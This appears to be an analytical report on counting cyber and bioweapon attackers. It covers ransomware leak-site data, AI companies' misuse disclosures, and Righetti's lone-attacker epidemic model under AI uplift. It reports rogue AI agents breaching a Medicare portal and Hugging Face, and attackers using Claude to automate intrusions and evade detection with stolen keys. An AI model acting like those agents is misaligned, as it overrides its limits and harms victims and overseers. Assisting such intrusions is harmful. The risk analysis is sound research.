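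Two sources give very different factors for estimating total victims from the number listed on leak sites, and neither factor is reliable. The leaked panel gives a factor of about 8.6 (103 ÷ 12), but it covers only one small programme. For the earlier period, Gray and colleagues counted 1,876 victims on the leak site and at least 2,110 who negotiated, which gives a factor of about 1.1. This is too low if many of the listed victims never negotiated. Quinn reports in *Ransomware “Supergroups” Emerge After Record‑Breaking Year of Attacks* that gangs listed 7,458 victims in 2025. Applying the two factors to that number gives totals of about 64,000 and 8,400.

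Payment records have a different weakness, which is that one ransom can be larger than all the others combined. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced 6.8 bitcoins to addresses in the leaked chats. It missed a ransom of about 21 bitcoins, worth $2 million, apparently because the data ended before the ransom's address appeared in a chat. Gray and colleagues found the payment by searching for a transaction of the right size and date. Including it roughly quadruples the revenue traced to the gang but adds only one payment to the count.

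### How many groups are active

Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. A *brand* is the name criminals use for an operation, whereas a ransomware *family* is a set of programs that share code or other features. Companies that monitor leak sites have published more recent figures. The table combines a weekly count from eCrime.ch's *Weekly Ransomware & Data Leak Intelligence* (2026), a quarterly count from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, and yearly counts from Quinn, DigiWorld's *Ransomware surge* and Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026).

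| Period | Active groups | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| One week in September 2026 | 40 | 173 |
| January to March 2026 | More than 70 | 2,122 |
| 2025 | 124 | 7,458 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 146 (as of June 2026) | 7,551 |

The number of active groups rises with the length of the period because a group usually needs only one post to be counted. On the last day of the September week, 101 leak sites were online, but only 40 had posted in the previous seven days.

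The average number of victims per group is also misleading. The five largest groups accounted for 43.6% of victims in the year to March 2026, or about 660 each. If the other 141 groups accounted for the rest, they averaged about 30 each. Multiplying LockBit's victim count at its peak by all 146 groups would overestimate the total many times over.

The number of listed victims has clearly risen. *The State of Ransomware in Q2 2026* (Emsisoft) reports just over 2,000 listed victims in the first half of 2023 and well over 4,500 in the first half of 2026. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000 attacks from July to September 2026. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups' share of activity fell below half in that quarter, so the growth did not come only from a few big gangs.

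Emsisoft used two public trackers whose totals differed by 3.9% over 42 months. Both trackers collect posts from the same leak sites, so their agreement isn't evidence that they miss few victims. Capture–recapture, which estimates the number of missed victims from the overlap between lists, would fail for the same reason.

Security companies that rely on other data can see a different trend. TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* describes attacks as declining. Kaspersky counts many attacks from what its security software detects on customers' computers. Its detections could fall while the number of listed victims rises if gangs attack fewer but more valuable targets, steal data without encrypting anything, or concentrate on organisations that use other companies' products.

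### New names and shared affiliates

Of the 124 groups active in 2025, 73 were new, but many of their members had probably worked in earlier groups. Europol found that ransomware operations are often short-lived and quick to rebrand, and that different brands share some administrators and affiliates. If a gang closes and reopens under another name in the same year, a tracker counts it twice. For example, if 30 of the 73 new groups had already appeared under another name that year, the 124 brands would represent 94 organisations.

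The FBI groups INC, Lynx and Sinobi as one variant in its list of leading ransomware, according to SecurityWeek, but a tracker that counts brands could count them as three. Europol says leaked code and AI tools make it easier for criminals to create their own versions. An increase in the number of brands after the release of a capable AI model would therefore be weak evidence that more people had become attackers.

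Affiliates also move between gangs or work for several at once. Trellix found one who told a victim that RansomHub had closed and that the negotiation would continue at LockBit. Another apparently tried to negotiate with a Swedish company through LockBit's panel in January 2025, and RansomHub listed the company the following month. Adding up several gangs' affiliates would count such people more than once, and adding up the gangs' victims could count some victims more than once. Castaño and colleagues think that at least seven LockBit affiliates from before the 2024 seizure came back, which would mean that LockBit's own two totals overlap.

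The most capable criminals are the most likely to be missing from the records. Europol distinguishes public programmes, which almost anyone can join, from semi-closed groups that recruit selectively and closed groups whose members have often worked together for years. Closed groups write their own software and buy few criminal services, so they seldom appear in seized or leaked data. In the leaked LockBit panel, which anyone could join for $777, 62 of the 75 accounts were labelled "newbie". Such records are useful for studying the attackers whom an AI model might help most, but they are a poor sample of more capable attackers.

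### State operations and named clusters

Researchers who count state operations depend on what victims, governments and security companies disclose. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a public dataset run by a group of European research institutes, collects publicly reported incidents with a political dimension and records the suspected attacker and who made the accusation. It has recorded a few thousand incidents since 2000, whereas ransomware gangs listed more than 7,000 victims in 2025 alone.

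One incident in such a dataset can involve many victims, so incident counts aren't equivalent to counts of victims on leak sites. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received it, and US officials later said the attackers broke into about 100 of the companies and nine federal agencies. An analyst could record this as one operation, about 109 victims or about 18,000 compromised customers. Counting one operation instead of 109 victims would make the estimated attempt rate more than 100 times lower.

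The data also depend on who reports. Governments often accuse rivals and seldom publicise their allies' operations. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger) describes a January 2026 European Commission proposal to make ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a hub for sharing threat information. If the plan works, recorded incidents could rise without any increase in attacks by states.

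Security companies try to identify attackers by grouping intrusions with similar tools, servers and methods into a *threat cluster*. Each company sees mainly its own customers' networks and applies its own grouping rules. One company might see three intrusions that share a server and attribute them to one group, while another sees only two of them, misses the connection and records two groups. Even when companies recognise the same attackers, they use different names. Mandiant calls the group behind the SolarWinds operation APT29, Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard and CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear.

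Microsoft said in 2024 that it tracked more than 1,500 threat groups, while CrowdStrike put its total at 257 early the next year. The totals are so far apart because a company that labels every unexplained cluster of activity will have a longer list than one that waits until it is confident who the attackers are. Neither total is a count of organisations, and adding the two would count many groups twice.

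### What victims report

Complaints to the police capture some attacks that never reach a leak site. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists 3,611 complaints about ransomware and 191,561 about phishing and similar deception in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million, according to Security Point Break (2026). The FBI warned that such figures are often too low because many victims leave out lost business and the cost of repairs.

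Surveys also reach victims who never filed a complaint. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of the 2,180 businesses surveyed had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, most often phishing. About 1% had experienced a ransomware crime, which scales up to an estimated 19,000 businesses nationally. One per cent of the sample is only about 22 businesses, so each represented several hundred others.

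At the same 1% rate, about 60,000 of America's roughly six million firms with employees would experience ransomware in a year, more than 16 times the number of complaints to the FBI. Part of this gap must come from victims who don't report the attack to the FBI. But American firms may face a different rate, and a firm that wouldn't report an attack to the police might still mention it in a survey.

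*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains that a few unchecked answers can dominate a survey's estimate of total losses, because most respondents have lost nothing and a few have lost a great deal. Exaggerated answers don't cancel out either, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In one of their examples, 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, so a single false claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

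The title refers to surveys in which men report far more female partners than women report male partners. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages should match. A few men with very high answers account for much of the difference.

The same problem can affect a count of attacks. Suppose 2,000 surveyed firms represent 1.4 million firms, so each answer counts 700 times. Nineteen firms report one ransomware attempt each, and one reports 200 because its staff counted every suspicious email they blocked.

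| | With the unusual firm | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated attempts | 153,300 | 13,300 |
| Estimated firms attacked | 14,000 | 13,300 |

One survey response accounts for 91% of the attempts but hardly affects the number of firms attacked, so the number of firms is safer to use. That number can still be badly wrong when attacks are rare. If 1% of firms experienced ransomware and 1% of the others reported it by mistake, the survey's estimate would be about twice the true number.

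### Why attackers are harder to count than attempts

Cyberattacks leave evidence on victims' computers, and extortionists have a reason to announce them, but neither the evidence nor the announcements show how many people took part. The same is true outside ransomware. Europol links NoName057(16), a pro-Russian network that floods websites with traffic, to 73 attacks a day, or about 27,000 a year. Police issued nine arrest warrants and warned more than 1,000 supporters that they could be legally liable. That is about 27 attacks a year per supporter, but many supporters can join the same attack, so this is not the number each would have carried out alone.

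An analyst can't estimate total attempts directly, without counting attackers, if a model's release might bring in new attackers, because the analyst then has to judge how active they would be. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about AI's effect on the numbers of attackers and attempts than about its effect on the chance of success.

The effect of new attackers depends heavily on how active they are, as LockBit's leaked panel shows. By Searchlight Cyber's count, the five busiest affiliates conducted 139 negotiations, about two-thirds of the 208 chats in the leak. If a model's release led 100 more people to join, they would add about 770 negotiations a year at the average account's rate, about 270 at the rate of the 70 less active accounts, and about 7,700 if the model made them as productive as the top five.

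## Attempted misuse recorded by AI companies

LockBit's records became public only after police or a hacker took them. Companies that host AI models also keep records, because every request passes through their servers. An attacker who asks a model for help with an operation may therefore leave evidence before there is a victim. Incident databases seldom capture attempts this early.

AI companies often can't see the outcome of the misuse they record. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may notice a covert propaganda campaign while its operators are still building it, but can no longer see it once it goes live. Leak sites, by contrast, show victims but not preparation. To estimate a success rate, an analyst would have to match cases across both kinds of source.

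### What each company counts

Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic analysed banned accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI published case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Google's Threat Intelligence Group covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), most recently in November.

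| Source | Period, or date of report | What it counts | Number | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts banned for cyber misuse | 832 | Cyber attackers of all skill levels |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | Groups and operations | 6 cyber groups, 9 influence operations, and cases in five other areas | States, criminals, spyware sellers, propagandists, individuals |
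| OpenAI | February 2026 | Case studies | 8 | Mostly scammers and influence operators |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Clusters of accounts | 2 | Influence operators, probably in China |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Operations | 2 | Russian and Iranian influence operators |
| Google | November 2026 | Tools, incidents and groups | Several | Criminals, North Korean hackers, state-backed propagandists |

An analyst can't turn any of these numbers into an attempt rate. Case studies have no denominator, and Guru and colleagues give neither the number of people using Claude nor the total number of accounts that Anthropic banned. The 832 accounts would be 83 per million users if 10 million people had used Claude that year, or 8 per million if 100 million had. Both figures would understate even the rate of bans, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Heavy users are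 probably overrepresented among those accounts.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers, because one account can belong to a whole organization. One that Anthropic removed belonged to a French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites. Counting everyone who worked on an operation can include people who weren't attackers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russian operation in OpenAI's October report employed researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

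### The November 2025 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. AI CERTs, a certification company, describes this figure as a share of the tactical steps. People chose the targets and made the main decisions.

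Guru and colleagues gave the group their maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used at least as wide a range of techniques. The group scored higher because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry an attack from one stage to the next by itself. Ranking attackers by their range of techniques would have placed this group above most others but would not have singled it out.

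The share of the work done by AI limits how many more attacks the same staff could run. If AI does 80% of the work on each attack, they could run up to five times as many as before, and if it does 90%, up to ten times as many. The real increase is probably smaller, because AI's share is measured in steps rather than hours, and the steps left to people, choosing targets and reviewing stolen data, may be the slowest.

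Anthropic's September 2026 report describes four more operations with a count of targets:

| Who ran it | Targets | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |
| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | About 30, in four days | Not given |
| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 | At least 3 |
| A Russian espionage group | More than 20 | At least 8 |

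The hacktivist's campaign lasted about a month. By comparison, LockBit affiliates who negotiated with at least one victim negotiated with an average of about 11 a year. This comparison exaggerates the effect of AI because Anthropic picked a striking case, while the LockBit figure is an average that the busiest affiliates far exceeded. The breach counts also can't be used to estimate the usual chance of success, because failed operations are less likely to be worth a case study.

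The table shows that a rise in attacks need not mean a rise in attackers. Suppose that 100 attackers each attempt ten attacks a year, and a new model lets each of them attempt 30. An analyst who sees 3,000 attacks and still assumes ten per attacker will conclude that there are 300 attackers. This mistake might not affect a forecast of next year's attacks, but it would lead the analyst to believe that the model had drawn 200 more people into crime when it had drawn in none.

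Automated attempts are also less independent than attempts by separate people. The criminal actor in the table found one method that worked and repeated it against all 30 companies with small changes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 30 attempts produce three successes on average. The chance of at least one success is 96% if the attempts are independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together, in which case a success means 30 victims. Automated attacks will therefore tend to come in bursts, as terrorist campaigns do.

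The number of targets depends on what is counted as a target. Anthropic's count for the Russian group includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, which Murray and colleagues would sometimes leave out of the number of attempts.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state and criminal attackers. The cases don't fully support this, because Anthropic sees only the operations that used Claude and that it detected, and the most capable states are the most likely to use their own models or hide well. The cases are better evidence that small teams have become more capable. The hacktivist would rank no higher than OC2 on RAND's scale by head count alone, but Anthropic judged that a campaign like the hacktivist's would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

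### Which attempts reach the reports

A company can report only the misuse it finds. Anthropic finds misuse through automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. The company first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. More tips or more staff would produce more reported cases even if misuse stayed the same.

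Better detection can also change the apparent mix of attackers. Among the 832 accounts, the share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to this rise. A larger share of a selected group doesn't establish their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

Some attackers hide behind legitimate customers. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on stolen access keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic caught this case, but similar ones could go unnoticed or lead a company to suspect the wrong customer. Careful attackers are therefore the most likely to be missing from company records, much as closed ransomware groups are missing from leaked criminal records.

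Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI's June and October reports cover only influence operations, so their lack of cyber cases doesn't imply that cyber attackers had stopped using ChatGPT. A rise in published cases from one year to the next could come from a change in editorial policy.

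Some attackers return after being banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back with new accounts after the company wrote about it in October 2024. If every banned user returned once and was banned again, 832 bans would represent 416 people.

Some attackers also use models from more than one company, so adding the companies' totals together would count some of them more than once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that individual groups were increasingly using several models, and OpenAI's February 2026 update again found attackers using different models at different stages of their work.

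Two companies could in principle compare their lists of banned groups and use capture–recapture, which relies on the overlap between lists, to estimate how many groups both had missed. But they would first have to recognise the same people behind different accounts. The companies also warn each other, so their lists would not be independent and the estimate would probably be too low.

Intent is the hardest thing to judge from a log. Guru and colleagues' risk score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so a user with no clear intent can still score highly. Their example is a beginner who accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting. Including that person makes sense for a safety team, but not for a count of attempts, which have to be deliberate. Attackers can also be mistaken for legitimate users. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected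 rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims under schemes that pay researchers for reporting security flaws, so part of that person's activity would have looked like legitimate research.

### What the developer stops seeing after a release

When people download a model's weights and run them on their own machines, the developer receives no logs. Releasing the weights can therefore both increase the number of attempts at misuse and remove a source of data on them.

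Suppose 1,000 people a year misuse a hosted model and the company detects 400 of them. Another developer then publishes the weights of a similar model, half of the 1,000 switch to it, and 300 new people start misusing it. If the company still detects 40% of those who remain, its count falls from 400 to 200, while the number of people misusing the two models rises from 1,000 to 1,300. Anyone relying only on the company's reports would think misuse had halved.

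Some evidence would remain, because not all of it comes from the developer's logs. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, work for hacked organisations and Google's own research. The November edition describes an AI attack system that Google found on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. Investigators can find such servers whichever model the attacker uses, but they mostly find those of careless attackers.

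There is some independent evidence that attackers use open-weight models. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported malware that called AI models while running. One of them was the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder, according to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*. Russian state hackers used that malware against Ukraine, and it reached the model through Hugging Face, which hosts open models. An earlier criminal chatbot, WormGPT, was reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J.

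These cases show that such use happens but not how common it is. The Qwen case also shows that an open-weight model can still leave logs when someone else hosts it, although the host holds them, not the developer. An attacker who ran the same model on their own hardware would have left no such logs. Because detection is so unlikely, an analyst should expect few public cases whether such use is rare or widespread.

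A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights could at least record a baseline: the number of users, the number of suspected attackers, and an estimate from tests of the share of attackers it catches. The baseline would probably understate misuse after the weights are published, since some people avoid a service they know is monitored.

### Incidents with no human attacker

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, a news article about Google's November report, that rogue OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July.

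Attack databases have no obvious place for these incidents, because the usual definitions of an actor and an attempt assume that somebody meant to attack. Recording OpenAI as the attacker would add an AI company to the list of capable hacking groups. Marking the attacker as "unknown" would be just as misleading, because readers might mistake the incident for an undetected criminal or state operation. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but a company can be legally responsible for a breach it did not intend.

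An incident should count as a human attempt if any person chose the harmful goal, even if AI did all the work unsupervised. The Chinese-speaking team in Anthropic's report had 13 agents collecting material on a schedule without supervision, but the incident qualifies because people had built the system for that purpose. Incidents in which nobody chose the harmful goal belong in a separate category, where their victims still count towards total harm but the incidents don't affect the attempt rate of any human tier.

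Incidents in the separate category also need a different denominator. Incidents per million agent tasks would be more informative than incidents per actor, because a company can run thousands of copies of one agent. The company running the agents could calculate this rate from its logs. For an agent running on downloaded weights, investigators might have only the victim's records, which may not show whether a person ordered the attack.

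## Lone attackers: from population data to an attack rate

No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so databases and company records contain no cases from which to calculate a rate. Righetti started instead from the number of people who could afford to try. Some of his inputs come from good data on education and wealth, but others, including the attempt rate, are mostly judgement.

His definitions are narrow. A lone attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, who wants to cause harm and isn't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplied six factors:

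**Expected deaths per year = people who could afford to try × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

*Laboratory success* is the chance that a person could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. *Operational success* is the chance that someone who managed this would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. The first three factors together give the number of capable people.

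### Who could afford to try

Righetti's three groups include laboratory biologists, who have a biology doctorate that involved practical laboratory work, and science graduates, who have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He began with the United States, which has detailed data on degrees, and scaled the results up to the world.

| | Laboratory biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
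|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Number of cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| World total as a multiple of the US total | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Righetti's final figure | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |

People aged 20 to 64 make up 45 yearly cohorts. Righetti counted fewer cohorts for the two groups with degrees because American universities awarded only 35–40% as many of these degrees in the late 1970s as they do now, and older graduates' skills may be out of date. One reviewer of his model objected to leaving out everyone over 65.

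Righetti estimated that an attacker would need between $10,000 and $100,000, and used data on Americans' net worth to estimate what share of people had that much. He adjusted the share up because graduates are richer than average, and down because Americans who joined foreign terrorist groups were mostly young, and young people have less money. He gave the age adjustment about half its full weight because two well-known lone attackers with advanced education were older. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was 35 to 55 during his bombing campaign. Bruce Ivins was 55 in 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later held Ivins, a government researcher with access to secure laboratories, solely responsible, according to CTC Sentinel (2026).

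Righetti multiplied US figures by 3.5 to estimate world totals. This is well below the 25 implied by the US share of world population (about 4%), because Americans make up a larger share of the world's wealthy and highly educated people. The US share of world economic output implies a multiple of 6.6, and its share of virology doctorates implies about 3. Science degrees in eleven large countries imply 11, but only 3.6 without China and India, so choosing 3.5 comes close to assuming that Chinese and Indian graduates could not afford to attempt an attack. A multiple of 11 would give 72 million science graduates instead of 23 million, although a smaller share of them would have enough money for an attempt.

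Righetti raised his final figure for laboratory biologists from 87,000 to 150,000 after comparing his estimates with unpublished work by a biosecurity consultancy, which readers can't check. With the lower figure, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.10% instead of 0.15%.

### How many could succeed

A person's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Righetti estimated that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles, based on case studies of past plots, research on how terrorists prepare and a survey. Of those who put in a month of effort, about 32% last three months, 16% last six months and 8% last a year. As a rough check, he looked at how long people keep to diets and New Year's resolutions.

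The survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) also asked how likely a science graduate would be to succeed in the laboratory. The median answer was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. On these figures, people who last at least a year would produce 63% of the graduates' successes, although they are 8% of those who start.

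Combining persistence with success gives about 11% for laboratory biologists and 1% for science graduates. Other methods gave very different estimates. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. Estimates based on error rates in other skilled work, including surgery and gliding, were 13% and 0.02%. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a laboratory biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed. He settled on 20% for laboratory biologists (90% interval 5–50%), 1% for science graduates (0.1–4%) and 0.05% for everyone else (0.005–0.2%).

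To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti looked at crimes that require secrecy and planning. Of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two (6%) injured the target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78%) succeeded. He put the chance at about 20% for novices in general, then raised it because people who had succeeded in the laboratory would be unusually able or determined.

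| | Laboratory biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 220 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% | |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 97,500 |

Righetti's published total of 89,000 (23,000–405,000) differs from the product of the central values because he ran 100,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and reported the median.

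Righetti's summary table labels operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but his text and calculation treat it as the share who succeed. Following the label would give about 233,000 capable people instead of 97,500. His operational success value for people without doctorates is also inconsistent, at 50% in his text but 26% or 33% in his tables. Using 26% reproduces his published risk. Using 50% would raise the number of capable people to about 170,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic only to 0.19%, because most of the risk comes from laboratory biologists.

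### How many would try

Righetti compared four kinds of evidence on how often people put in the month of effort that he counts as an attempt:

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How he used it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases involving biological agents | 0.01 | Estimate for science graduates |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | 0.1 | Rough equivalent |
| People with beliefs that could justify an epidemic | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower bound |
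| Survey answers about laboratory biologists | 1–100 | Upper bound |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01–100 | Upper bound |

The recorded cases are the 13 individuals in START's CBRN database who sought biological agents other than toxins. About half seem to have had a degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years gives a rate of 0.01 per million graduates per year. Some of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, but Righetti assumed that unrecorded cases roughly offset this.

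Righetti's main-text figure for assassination plots appears to be a mistake. He gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which is 0.08 per million and rounds to 0.1. But an average of about 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years comes to roughly 14 billion person-years, so the 32 plots amount to about one per 400 million person-years. His appendix gives the correct rate, 0.0025 per million, which makes the main-text rate about 30 times too high.

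For the estimate based on beliefs, Righetti judged how many Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or extreme environmental views, partly from the size of online communities. He then estimated what share would support violence, act on their views and choose to cause an epidemic. The median result was one attempt per 2.1 billion people per year, or 0.0005 per million. He treated this as a lower bound because it leaves out attackers with no ideology. The survey answers were far higher, and two respondents' answers implied that one person in 1,000 would try each year. Righetti suspected that some people had misread the question.

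He chose 0.3 attempts per million per year for laboratory biologists (0.03–3), 0.03 for science graduates (0.003–0.3) and 0.01 for everyone else (0.003–0.3). He gave biologists the highest rate because they know more about the option and have a better chance of success, which may make trying more attractive. Ivins fits that pattern, but he is a single case, and anthrax does not spread from person to person. Four of the reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought they were more likely to.

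Mauroni argues that a disturbed loner who wants to kill can simply buy a rifle, which is a reason to expect a low rate of biological attacks by people without training. Righetti likewise suggests that easier weapons may explain why few attackers would work on a biological one for long.

Multiplying the chosen rates by the number of capable people gives 0.0077 attempts a year, or about one every 130 years. Laboratory biologists are a fifth of the capable people but account for 76% of these attempts. Righetti gives each attempt by a capable person a 20% chance (10–40%) of causing an epidemic. This estimate draws heavily on private conversations with experts. Multiplying it by the yearly number of attempts gives the 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic.

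In his appendix, however, Righetti estimates an attempt rate of 0.001 per million people per year (0.0002–0.02). That is a thirtieth of the rate he uses for science graduates and a tenth of the rate he uses for everyone else.

### A check against recorded cases

If people who would fail try as often as those who would succeed, Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year across all 220 million people. Righetti does not compare this total with the record, so the comparison below is not his.

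Laboratory biologists would make 0.045 of these attempts, science graduates 0.6 and everyone else 2.0. About one attempt in 340 would come from a capable person.

| | Expected attempts, 1993–2024 | Recorded individuals |
|---|---|---|
| With a science degree | 21 | 6 or 7 |
| Without one | 64 | 6 or 7 |
| Total | 85 | 13 |

The expected number is more than six times the recorded one. It is somewhat too high because there were fewer graduates in the 1990s. But the 13 include people who sought agents that could not have caused an epidemic, so the real gap may be wider.

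One explanation is that most attempts leave no record. By Righetti's estimates, 84% of people who put in a month of effort give up before six months, and many of them may never come to anyone's attention. Of the 2.6 attempts a year, about 0.4 would last six months, or about 14 over the whole period. That is close to the 13 recorded cases, though the match is partly luck, since nobody knows how long an attempt usually has to last before it becomes public. Abandoned attempts could therefore explain the gap even if police haven't kept dozens of cases quiet, although specialists suspect that many ricin cases go unpublicised.

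Alternatively, the assumed rates may be too high. The appendix's rate of 0.001 per million implies 0.22 attempts a year, or seven over the period. This would fit the record if about half of the 13 wanted to cause an epidemic and few attempts went unrecorded.

We can't tell from the record whether the attack rate is high or low, because a high rate with poor recording can produce the same number of known cases as a low rate with good recording. But the rate for people without science degrees looks the most doubtful. Their expected attempts are about ten times the recorded cases, compared with about three times for people with degrees. Untrained people are also more likely to make mistakes that attract attention, so their attempts should be easier to notice.

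Lowering that rate would barely change Righetti's estimate of current risk, because people without science degrees account for only about 3% of attempts by capable people. The check also provides almost no evidence about laboratory biologists, who matter most. At 0.3 per million, they would be expected to make about 1.4 attempts in 32 years, with a 24% chance of making none.

### What an AI model would change

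Righetti's main AI scenario begins with a hypothetical trial in which AI raises science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. In his simulations, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

The risk rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that try less often. Capable people average 0.079 attempts per million people per year before the change and 0.050 after it, even though Righetti assumes that people without doctorates would try twice as often once they had a better chance of success. Without that assumption, the risk would rise about fourfold.

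The scenario contains several such assumptions beyond the result of the trial. Adding them one at a time, using the central values, shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Capable people | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 618,000 | 0.47% |
| Laboratory biologists' success also doubles to 40% | 637,000 | 0.58% |
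| Everyone else's success also rises from 0.05% to 1% | 1,131,000 | 0.68% |
| People without doctorates also try twice as often | 1,131,000 | 1.13% |

The ten-point gain alone would triple the risk. The largest single increase comes from the doubled attempt rates, which a laboratory trial could not measure. Righetti considers the effect plausible, but two or three reviewers thought it too speculative to include.

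The scenario also includes AI help with planning, but Righetti leaves operational success unchanged. People of more ordinary ability would now get through the laboratory stage, and he assumes that this would roughly cancel the benefit of the planning help.

The appendix's lower attempt rate would matter much more with AI than without it. Suppose it applied to everyone without a doctorate, while laboratory biologists kept their rate of 0.3 per million. The current risk would fall only from 0.15% to 0.12%. If the lower rate were doubled as before, the risk with AI would fall from about 1.1% to 0.28%. AI would then roughly double the risk, because nearly all the new capable people would come from groups that hardly ever attempt attacks.

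Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year in Righetti's main scenario. In a more extreme scenario, technology also makes epidemics more likely to take hold and more deadly. Expected deaths then reach 52,000 a year, although the number of capable people stays at 981,000. An analyst who tracked only that number would miss most of the increase.

### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records to give their own values for his model. He reports the group's 90% ranges alongside his own.

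| | Capable people now | Capable people with AI | Yearly risk now | Yearly risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Six experts | 75,000 (20,000–238,000) | 350,000 (50,000–850,000) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| All 11 reviewers | Not given | Not given | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

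The reviewers' estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 a year without further AI help (100–68,000) and 8,000 with it (550–250,000).

The experts broadly agreed with Righetti about current risk but expected AI to increase it less. Their central estimates imply that the number of capable people would rise less than fivefold and that the risk would rise threefold. Their agreement on current risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read a draft containing his estimates before giving their own.

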